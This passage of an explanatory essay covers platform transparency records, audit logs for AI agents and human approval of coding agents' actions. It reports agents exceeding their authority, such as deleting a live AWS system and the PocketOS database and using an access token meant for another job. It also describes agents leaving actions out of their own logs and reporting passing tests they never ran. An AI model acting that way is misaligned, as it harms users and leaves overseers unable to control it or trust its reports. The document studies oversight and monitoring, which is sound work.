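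These are rolling totals. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that statements are removed from the search page after 180 days and from the downloadable files after 18 months, when the Commission moves them to an internal archive. Robodebt ran for more than four years, so a public file that kept decisions for 18 months would have lost the early ones long before the government stopped the scheme.

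The database also omits the post, video or listing itself, so someone checking a decision usually can't tell whether a removal was right. It leaves out the appeal options too, which the Commission considers relevant only to the user who received the statement.

### Two sets of figures from the same platforms

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353 million statements that the EU's eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. The platforms formally complied but often left out optional details, and some statements conflicted with the platforms' other disclosures.

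Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, examined 1.58 billion statements from the same eight platforms, covering eight months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They found no meaningful change in reported moderation around the vote. The statements alone do not show whether the platforms did not adapt or adapted in ways the format was too coarse to record.

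Large platforms also publish periodic reports on how much content they moderate. A stricter test became possible in 2025, when new templates required these reports to use the same categories as the database. The European Commission expected this to help people find mismatches between the reports and the database.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, looked for them in the second half of 2025, using all 630 million statements from the eight platforms. The table shows the restrictions that six of the platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, and its two columns should match.

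| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

YouTube reported about 176 times as many of these actions as it recorded in the database. X files statements only about illegal content, so nearly 21 million of its actions have no public record. For some other actions, the database count is higher. Snapchat filed 1.76 million statements about actions that followed users' notices of illegal content, but its report lists 2,961.

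The entries on automation are no more reliable. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their 237 million statements as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% of its 169 million decisions as partially automated, though it reported that software alone made a very high share of them. These three platforms together filed nearly two-thirds of the statements in the study. If their reports are right and they still fill in the field this way, software makes a larger share of the decisions than the Commission's figure of 43%.

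X marked nearly all its statements as not automated, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because almost every one concerned content posted the same day. X's median delay in filing statements was 31 days, compared with 18 at TikTok and practically none at LinkedIn and Snapchat.

Trujillo and colleagues suspect that each company produces the two disclosures through partly separate workflows. They scored X's database entries at 1 out of 5 and its reports at 4.67, though these scores involve judgement, unlike the mismatched counts. They recommend clearer definitions of full and partial automation, and software that checks each report before publication. Such checks would catch wrong codes and missing fields, but a mismatch between totals wouldn't show which figure was wrong.

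### What a reader needs from a record

Even if every platform filed on time and all the totals matched, a seller who looked up the removal of her own listing might learn almost nothing. Brandes, an independent researcher, asks what a decision record must contain to be *sufficient*, and starts from four things a reader should be able to do with it: explain the result, know its limits, repeat the decision (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. The record must also be true.

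Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. To justify each question, Brandes imagines a record that contains answers to only the other nine and identifies which use is no longer possible. For example, a reader who isn't told where to send an objection may understand a decision perfectly but be unable to challenge it.

An invented case shows the difference this makes. A marketplace removes an advert for a used child car seat. The manufacturer has recalled seats of this model made before March 2024, and the advert names the model but not the date of manufacture. The marketplace's software removes any advert for a recalled model unless the advert shows that the seat was made after the recall period. The table gives two records of this decision and Brandes's assessment of whether the database format has a place for each answer.

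| Question | Place in the format | Thin record | Sufficient record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the claim, and who made it? | Partly | Prohibited product | The recall filter flagged the seat as possibly recalled |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | No | Blank | The recall covers only seats made before March 2024, and the advert gives no date |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Yes | "Listing violated our policy" | The advert's text and photos on 2 November, and version 3 of the recall notice |
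| Who or what decided? | Yes | The platform, fully automated | Version 8 of the recall filter, which the product safety team authorised |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Yes | Product policy | Section 4: remove recalled models unless the advert shows a later date. The model matched, and the filter found no date |
| What was the result, where and for how long? | Yes | Removed in the EU | Removed in the EU from 2 November until the seller provides a later date |
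| What does the result not establish? | Partly | Blank | That this seat is unsafe, or that the seller broke the law |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | No | Blank | The recall is in force, and the advert has no date |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | No | Blank | Yes, by running the same filter on the saved advert and notice |
| How can someone challenge it? | No | Blank | Send a photo of the date label to the product safety team |

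With a few dates and codes added, the thin record would satisfy the database's required fields. The format can record four of the ten answers in full and two in part, but not the other four. Leaving out the appeal route doesn't break the law, because the platform must give it to the user in the private statement.

A platform could reasonably object that ten answers are too many for the removal of an obvious spam message. Brandes agrees that an ordinary log entry is enough when nothing was in doubt. Such decisions probably make up a large share of the database, but nobody knows how large, because the format has no field for what was in doubt.

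### Twenty-five real statements

Platforms could use the free-text fields to answer the questions that have no dedicated field. To see whether they do, Brandes went through the 396 platforms listed in the database in random order, skipping those with no statement on the chosen day, and took one statement from each until there were 25. Of these statements, 23 date from 2 November 2026. A language model graded all 25 against the ten questions, and Brandes checked the grades.

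Only 2 of the 25 statements addressed any of the four missing questions in free text. One described a user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which indicated some doubt. The other explained that a host could return to offering short-term stays by updating a registration. None of the 25 mentioned how to challenge the decision or whether anyone could repeat it.

Platforms also made poor use of a field that does exist. In 18 statements, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Partway through the work, Brandes adopted a stricter reading, which raises the number to 24. The only explanation that was good under both readings was for a browser extension, which was removed because it requested two named permissions that it did not use.

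The sample is very small. It gives a small marketplace the same weight as TikTok, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of the 4.7 billion statements is inadequate. No independent person repeated the grading, and Brandes had already designed a record format and wrote the ten questions with it in mind. However, anyone can check the clearest failures, such as one platform's use of the word "VIDE", French for "empty", to fill the required field for facts.

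### A complete record can still be false

Software accepts "VIDE" because it can check only the form of a record, such as whether a field contains text or an end date comes after a start date. Brandes distinguishes form from adequacy (whether the answers are specific enough to use), truth, and merits (whether the decision was right).

The car seat record shows why these need different checks. "Listing violated our policy" has the right form, but a reader can see that it explains nothing. If the software never looked for a date and removed the advert because the seller's account was new, the sufficient record in the table could stay the same, and reading it would not reveal that it was false. The record could also be true but the decision wrong, because the filter missed a label clearly showing "May 2025" in one of the photos. Someone who repeats the decision from the saved material will find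 that mistake.

To test how much automatic checks could catch, Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each with a single defect. The basic format check caught all 51 with a missing section and none of the other 113. It accepted a record in which every field that answers the ten questions was empty. Three further checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes had designed the checks and the defects together, so their success doesn't predict how many defects they would find in real records. A deliberately falsified record passed all four checks.

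A record of one removal also contains little about how the platform adopted its rule. Brandes discusses two approaches that cover more of the process. *Reviewability*, a framework by Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh, sets out what an organisation should record when it commissions a system, builds the model, makes decisions and investigates them. *Traceability*, as Joshua Kroll describes it, connects the purposes of governing a system with records of how it was built and what it did. Robodebt's most important records, the legal advice of 2014 and the cabinet proposal of 2015, would not have appeared in a public database of debt notices.

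### How keeping records changes behaviour

Falsified records are a problem in practice as well as in theory. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping. The title refers to an organisation rearranging its work to produce records for accountability, and to the side effects of doing so.

Most respondents who had seen record-keeping change their organisation said the change was positive. But according to Brandes's summary of the survey, some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events into favourable categories or falsified entries. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. The survey doesn't establish how common this is, but it shows that an auditor can't assume the records are honest.

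Employees can also resist or adapt without falsifying anything. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of an employer that monitors office attendance with software and, to justify its decisions, documents how the software works. Employees who see the documentation may learn what the software measures and change their behaviour to suit it. The records can also become a form of surveillance, as Cigna's scorecards were for its doctors.

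### Why an agent's own log cannot prove it is complete

An AI agent often writes the only record of its actions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a firm that says "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Before anyone can check this, the firm has to specify the version of the approval policy, the emails and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

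Zhao and colleagues then prove that the agent's log alone can never confirm the claim. In one possible history, the agent sends two emails, both approved, and logs both. In another, it also sends a third email without approval and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log can't tell which history happened.

Cryptography doesn't solve this problem because it protects only the entries that exist. A company can sign each log entry and include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later changes detectable if an outside party holds a copy of a fingerprint. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. Fingerprints on the log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

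The remedy is to have a system that the agent doesn't control keep a second record. In an example that Zhao and colleagues constructed, every external email has to pass through a mail gateway, which keeps its own log, and a separate server records approvals. The agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments, but the gateway's log contains four. The auditor now knows that something is missing, but can't yet conclude that the agent sent the fourth email, because people might use the same account.

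The firm's claim is much easier to disprove than to confirm. One email from the agent disproves it if a complete approval log contains no matching approval. To confirm it, the auditor has to match every email in the period to an approval. A user's click on a button in the agent's own chat window doesn't count as a matching approval, because the agent's side wrote that record too.

Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method on a working system, and the proof assumes that the second writer is accurate. In the example, the firm also owns the gateway and the approval server, though other teams run them. Having separate teams protects against a faulty agent or a dishonest team, but an auditor who distrusts the whole firm would need a record from outside it.

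The DSA database has a similar weakness, because each platform writes both its statements and its report. "Trusted flaggers", expert organisations that national authorities approve to report illegal content, hold a partial independent record. YouTube reported 84 actions following their notices but filed one corresponding statement, and the flaggers could compare both figures with their own files. Nobody outside a platform has a comparable list of the removals it makes on its own initiative, because each affected user knows only about their own.

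The EU's AI Act doesn't require a second writer either. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, though for most of them this duty applies only from December 2027. Zhao and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Such an explanation is closer to a decision record than a log is, but it helps only people who know there was a decision. If an agent doesn't log an action, the company may not know it has anything to explain.

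### When agents pass work between companies

Suppose the marketplace replaces its filter with an agent that can't read the date label in the seller's photo. It sends the photo to an image-analysis company's agent, which passes it to a third company's text-recognition service. The service misreads "2025" as "2023", and the marketplace removes the advert.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* identifies three problems in such a chain. As with the revenue department's refund, it's unclear which step counts as the decision. The evidence is also split among the companies. The marketplace has the wrong date but not the version of the model that produced it. The text-recognition company may have the model version but not know that a sale depended on the date. Finally, each company can plausibly say that another was responsible.

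The paper reaches these conclusions by analysis and doesn't measure how often such failures occur. It also assesses how well different kinds of systems can fill in six parts of a decision record. It finds that a system that follows fixed rules can fill in five by design and the sixth in part, but a network of agents can't fully fill in any without changes to the framework.

Some of those changes are simple. All three companies could attach the same identifier to their records of the car seat and keep those records for as long as the seller can appeal. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving different people different views of the records under one identifier. A developer may need to see every step, while the seller may need only the action that affected her, the authority claimed for it, the company responsible and a way to correct it. The marketplace can require this of the image-analysis company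 by contract. But it has no contract with the text-recognition company, so it must rely on the image-analysis company to impose the same terms.

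## Approving a coding agent's actions, in theory and in experiments

A record can show who approved a change to a company's software without showing whether that person understood it. Coding agents make this gap easier to study because they ask for approval so often. A developer describes a task in plain language, and the agent reads files, runs commands and writes code. Before it takes an action, the agent may show a *permission prompt* asking the developer to approve it. Someone usually has to approve the finished code before it becomes part of the product.

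### A signature without understanding

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) models what happens when agents produce changes faster than people can review them. *G* is the number of decisions that need approval in a given time. *H*, the verification capacity, is the number that reviewers can meaningfully verify in that time. A company can raise *G* by running more agents in parallel, but *H* grows no faster than the number of reviewers.

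In the model, someone has *authority* over a decision if they hold the formal right to make it and the organisation recognises them as the decision-maker, whether or not they understand it. Someone has *capacity* if they can work out, in the time available, what the decision does, what it rests on and how it might fail. Capacity takes time, attention and access to the code itself, so an expert with thirty seconds doesn't have it. A *responsibility vacuum* exists for a decision *D* when:

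Occurred(*D*) and, for every *E*, not (Authority(*E*, *D*) and Capacity(*E*, *D*))

In words, the decision took effect, and no person or other entity *E* had both authority over it and the capacity to understand it. The decision may still have been a good one. Even an agent that understood its own change perfectly would not qualify as *E*, because it has no authority to approve the change. Romanchuk and Bondar apply the definition only to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong, such as payments and software releases.

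They derive the vacuum from five conditions: agents can generate decisions faster than any fixed human capacity, a person must formally approve each decision, nobody owns decisions as a batch, the organisation favours speed over thorough review, and it assigns authority one decision at a time. They argue that under these conditions, once *G* exceeds τ × *H*, where τ (tau) is a threshold, the reviewer keeps signing but relies on substitutes for understanding, such as a green tick from an automated test. They call this a phase transition rather than a gradual loss of quality.

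Romanchuk and Bondar present no data. They say their argument needs the threshold to exist but doesn't depend on its value.

### Three minutes for a fifteen-minute change

Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for reviewing and needs 15 minutes to understand each change, so *H* is 24 changes a day. If agents produce 120 changes a day, *G* is five times *H*, and the reviewer has three minutes for each change. That is enough time to read the description and see that the tests passed, but not to understand what the code does.

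How the reviewer uses the six hours determines whether understanding collapses or declines. The table compares a reviewer who spends equal time on every change with one who reads 24 changes properly and approves the rest unread.

| Changes a day | Minutes available for each | Understood if time is equal | Understood if the reviewer picks 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 12 | 0% | 80% |
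| 60 | 6 | 0% | 40% |
| 120 | 3 | 0% | 20% |

The sudden drop appears only if the reviewer divides the time equally and every change needs the full 15 minutes. Real changes vary, and a reviewer can understand a corrected spelling mistake in seconds. So the model shows that the reviewer must approve some changes without understanding them once *G* exceeds *H*, but it doesn't establish a phase transition. At 120 changes a day, even the selective reviewer approves 96 without understanding them, but can choose which ones.

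Romanchuk and Bondar see three options for the company. It can limit its agents' output to what people can verify, which in this example means either capping changes at 24 a day or having five reviewers. It can make someone answerable for a batch of changes or a whole system. Or it can authorize the software to approve changes and itself accept liability for the results, which formally acknowledges the responsibility vacuum without removing it.

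### Whether more automatic checks make it worse

Software teams often respond to a bad release by adding automatic checks, which run whenever someone proposes a change and test, for example, whether existing features still work. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that this makes the vacuum worse in an overloaded team. Seeing that a check has passed takes less time than reading code, so reviewers who are short of time look at the checks instead. Each new check gives them another reason not to open the code, and over time they stop treating reading it as part of the job. *H* then falls even though no one has left the team.

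Checks also cover only what someone thought to specify, and some cover less than they appear to. One of the paper's examples is a program that searches an agent's report for the words "tests: pass", which can appear even if the agent ran no tests. If the change later causes an accident, the reviewer points to checks that relied on the agent's own statement that it had finished.

This claim is about understanding, and it can be true even while the software improves. Suppose 20 of the 120 daily changes are faulty. Without checks, a reviewer who reads 24 changes at random finds four of the faults on average, and the other 16 reach customers. If new checks catch 15 faults and the reviewer stops reading altogether, only five reach customers, but nobody has understood any of the 120 changes. A manager who counts faults will see an improvement, but nobody will be able to explain to an investigator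 why one of the five got through.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that the checks missed, and sometimes introduced one that made the checks fail. Participants readily spotted faulty code when the failure was visible, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. People evidently rely on a visible failure to tell them when to look harder. But the experiment varied the defects and not the number of checks, so it can't show that adding a check makes people read less.

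### What Claude Code's users approve

Most of the large-scale data on permission prompts comes from Claude Code, a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Like the overrule rate of an insurer's doctors, the 97% approval rate for commands is hard to interpret on its own. If 99% of the commands were harmless, users who approved 97% would be slightly too strict. The figure for plans does show that people who click through commands can still refuse things, but they may do so because they prefer a different approach rather than because they have safety concerns. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents, also suggests that users often step in just before the work begins. The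 step that ends planning accounts for 0.1% of its nearly 2 million tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before the agent stops.

A plan is also much easier to judge than a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and even a developer who reads the prompt carefully learns very little about what that code will do.

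Many users turn off the approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have used a mode that bypasses permissions or have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rises to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people who have used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the agent and intervene instead of approving each step.

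That is plausible, though people who dislike the agent may have left long before their 750th session. The interruptions also have little to do with danger. Among the most common reasons, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching works well when an agent spends ten minutes heading in the wrong direction, but it can't stop a command that deletes a database in under a second, because there is no time to intervene.

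### 1,053 dangerous commands

Before Anthropic made *auto mode* the default in Claude Code, it tested whether people read permission prompts. In auto mode, a *classifier*, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, replaces most of these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the study changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved.

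Anthropic reports that the testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published comparisons are enough to work out the full set of outcomes:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a human reviewer would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. With reviewers like these, adding a person after the automated check would have improved the result by about half a percentage point, and the person would have had to answer every prompt in the session.

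The testers also got worse over a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading requests because they have seen so many. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, some of the drop could reflect the kind of person who clicks through 50 prompts quickly, rather than fatigue.

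The experiment's setting probably made people less likely to catch dangerous commands. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. A developer with access to a company's live database has more to lose. The experiment is good evidence that many people approve dangerous commands without noticing, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often an engineer would catch one at work.

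Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, since it commissioned the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several plans from 14 August 2026. In the same announcement, Anthropic says that auto mode lets the agent work for hours on large tasks and that its users complete about 25% more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that automated checking is better than constantly asking people, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He wants more independent confirmation of the separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

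Anthropic's own earlier results are more modest. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about 40. The post describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The August experiment is consistent with this, but suggests that such people are rare, at least among paid testers.

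Data from real use also favours auto mode, though this comparison was less controlled. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The important measure is how many dangerous commands run, which is the number proposed multiplied by the share that the check misses. The testers missed 910 and auto mode missed 116, about an eighth as many. If auto mode led people to use agents so much more that the agents proposed eight times as many dangerous commands, the gain would disappear. Nothing published suggests an increase that large, but a miss rate alone can't rule it out.

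### Rules that users write themselves

Users could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in an experiment with preregistered outcomes and analysis. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and spending. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

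One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and referred the other ten to the group, including all seven that overreached. Before the day began, the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approved every action | A model chose when to ask | Wrote their own rules |
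|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap with the second group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had to recruit extra people for the group with rules, which weakens the random assignment, but the participants recruited before then show a similar pattern.

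The rules failed because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and only 15 ran automatically. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked no necessary action, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They had a good reason to keep the option open, since they couldn't have known what the assistant would need.

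Fatigue alone doesn't easily explain this result, because the people with rules saw far fewer prompts than those asked about every action, yet approved a larger share of the overreaching actions they saw. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk. The study can't establish this, because their prompts covered only the actions they had chosen to be asked about. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs.

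The second group's result also shows how much the outcome depends on what a system does with uncertain actions. The model flagged ten actions as uncertain, including all seven that overreached, and people then approved 46% of the overreaching ones. Blocking all ten would have stopped those seven, but also three that the user needed.

These approvals may not have been mistakes. The participants were supervising an assistant that worked for them, and someone who decides that $12 of travel insurance is a good idea is entitled to buy it. Their approval validly authorized the purchase, even if it went beyond the original task. An employee, however, can't validly authorize an agent to access an employer's customer records just by deciding that it's a good idea.

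### Attention as a limited budget

If each prompt uses up some attention, asking about everything can be less safe than asking about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simulation. A reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* requests, then gets worse by two percentage points with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests so far − *C*))

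With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. An automated guard decides which of 125 actions to send to this reviewer. If it sends very few, it lets dangerous actions through, but if it sends all of them, the reviewer tires and misses more. Under the best policy in this case, the guard sends 64% of the actions and 42% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 57% when it sends everything.

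Turan says that this follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about people. The mix of actions is also unusual, because 83 of the 125 deserved either a human decision or a refusal. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary work, so a guard could probably leave out a larger share of approval requests. The imaginary reviewer is also much better than Anthropic's testers, who blocked about 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh, a lower rate than Turan assumes for a fully exhausted reviewer.

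*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) applies the same idea to the questions customer service agents ask, and gives each agent an interruption budget. With simulated users, agents with budgets took up less of the user's attention and scored higher overall than agents that could ask freely. The simulation doesn't show whether real people would use the attention they saved to read the remaining questions more carefully.

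A company could also try to make each review easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that shows what a task required and what the agent had assumed. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that *H* shouldn't be measured by speed, because reviewers can work faster and feel more confident without understanding the changes much better.

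*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes weak oversight to the design of agents. It notes that users have to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, using information organised around the agent's processing rather than their own needs. The opaque commands in the file damage reports support this explanation. The August experiment supports it less, because most testers there approved commands that were clearly dangerous.

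### What developers say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Code and actions need separate checks, because a command that reads a password file or deletes a folder may leave no trace in the finished code.

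Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often developers had used agents. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't explain the gap, and developers may have formed the habit of casual approval before they learned of the risks. Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less casual about approving several risky types of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at.

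Only 20% of the developers, 41 of 203, reported logging or auditing what their agents did. Many agents keep some history by default, so this figure is probably the share who deliberately keep or use such records. Even so, a developer who approves a harmful command without reading it and never looks at a log will learn of the mistake only from its effects, which may take weeks to appear.

Several answers in the survey by Wu and colleagues fit Romanchuk and Bondar's description, and suggest that these developers recognise they have the authority to approve code but lack the capacity to review it fully. 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half admitted that they sometimes let through code they only partly understood, because rewriting it would have taken too long. And 46% feared having to answer for code they only partly understood or that no longer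 felt like their own.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

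People who describe themselves as careful may be overestimating how careful they are, or they may be more careful than Anthropic's testers. The survey relies on self-reports, so it can't show which is true. Both surveys also recruited volunteers, partly through social media, and Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out incomplete, duplicate and suspicious ones.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Someone who has clicked "allow" forty times may trust the agent, or may be late for a deadline. If software turns those clicks into a permanent rule, the agent may gain lasting authority only because the person was tired or rushed. A refusal can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on by another route and could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit those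 refusals were meant to set. In the survey, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done.

### A threshold or a gradual decline

The evidence fits a gradual decline from a low starting point better than a collapse from a high one. Anthropic's testers went from blocking about 17% of dangerous commands to about 5%. Those two figures alone fit either a steady decline or a sudden drop. They are also averages, and an average would fall smoothly even if every tester stopped reading abruptly, as long as each stopped at a different time.

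The model fits the shape of the decline better than it fits the low start. Romanchuk and Bondar expect real review while *G* is below *H*, and expect understanding to disappear when the workload grows too large. But most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Yan's participants judged 18 actions, spent about eight seconds on each, and still approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Excessive workload is a poor explanation for either result. It seems more likely that people expected the next request to be as harmless as the last one and didn't think it was worth reading.

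The model may fit the approval of finished code better, since a reviewer may not have time to understand a large change. There is less evidence on this. Of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 12 worked at one company, and they mostly gave their agents relatively small tasks, which made the work easier to check afterwards. A team whose agents run for days may reach the limit of what it can review much sooner.

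None of these experiments varied the rate of requests while keeping everything else the same. A better test would randomly assign developers to 5, 20 or 80 requests an hour, plant the same dangerous command in each group and plot the results for each person. If attention declines only above a certain rate, a team can stay below that rate and trust its reviewers. If attention declines from the first request, every unnecessary request makes the next one slightly less useful, and a company should remove harmless requests even when its developers aren't busy.

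### Who answers when a classifier approves

In auto mode, a person no longer approves most actions. According to Anthropic, actions that only read information go ahead, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually reverse. For anything riskier, the classifier looks for permission in the user's messages and treats whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised unless those messages cover it. It also sees the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision. After the classifier refuses three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

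The classifier is an attempt to validate authority at machine speed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. It sometimes finds something that resembles consent and doesn't check how far it extends. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. An experienced colleague would probably ask before doing that.

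The classifier also leaves no written reasons to examine later for most of the actions it approves, because its fast first stage gives only a yes or a no and it reasons at length only about actions that this stage flags. A developer's click leaves no reasons either. As Romanchuk and Bondar point out, the log looks the same whether or not the person understood what they approved.

The company that ran the agent will usually be held responsible when an outsider suffers a loss, as Air Canada was for its chatbot. Responsibility within the company is harder to assign. Anthropic wrote the standard rules, an administrator may have changed or accepted them, and the developer typed the instruction that the classifier misread. Since August, a developer on an affected plan who never opened the settings may have delegated approval to software without much thought. Blaming that developer for a command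 they never saw would recreate the moral crumple zone with even less justification.

Romanchuk and Bondar's option of making someone answerable for a whole batch suits this arrangement better. A company could name one person to own the classifier's rules and error rate and to examine a random sample of what it allowed. If the classifier approves 10,000 actions a week, reviewing 100 of them at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours. That sample would almost certainly include an example of a fault that affects 5% of approvals, but would have less than a 10% chance of including one that affects 0.1%. Sampling therefore can't protect a company from a rare action that does permanent damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which depends on those requests being few and clear enough to read.

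## The AWS and PocketOS outages and the permissions behind them

In December 2025 a coding agent reportedly deleted part of a live system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. In April 2026 another agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The AWS agent reportedly had *inherited permissions*, meaning it could do whatever the engineer running it could do. The PocketOS agent used an access token created for a different job.

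### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

The Financial Times first reported the AWS outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. In mid-December, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. Rebuilding from scratch is a normal way to repair a test system, which can go offline without affecting customers, but here it interrupted the service for 13 hours.

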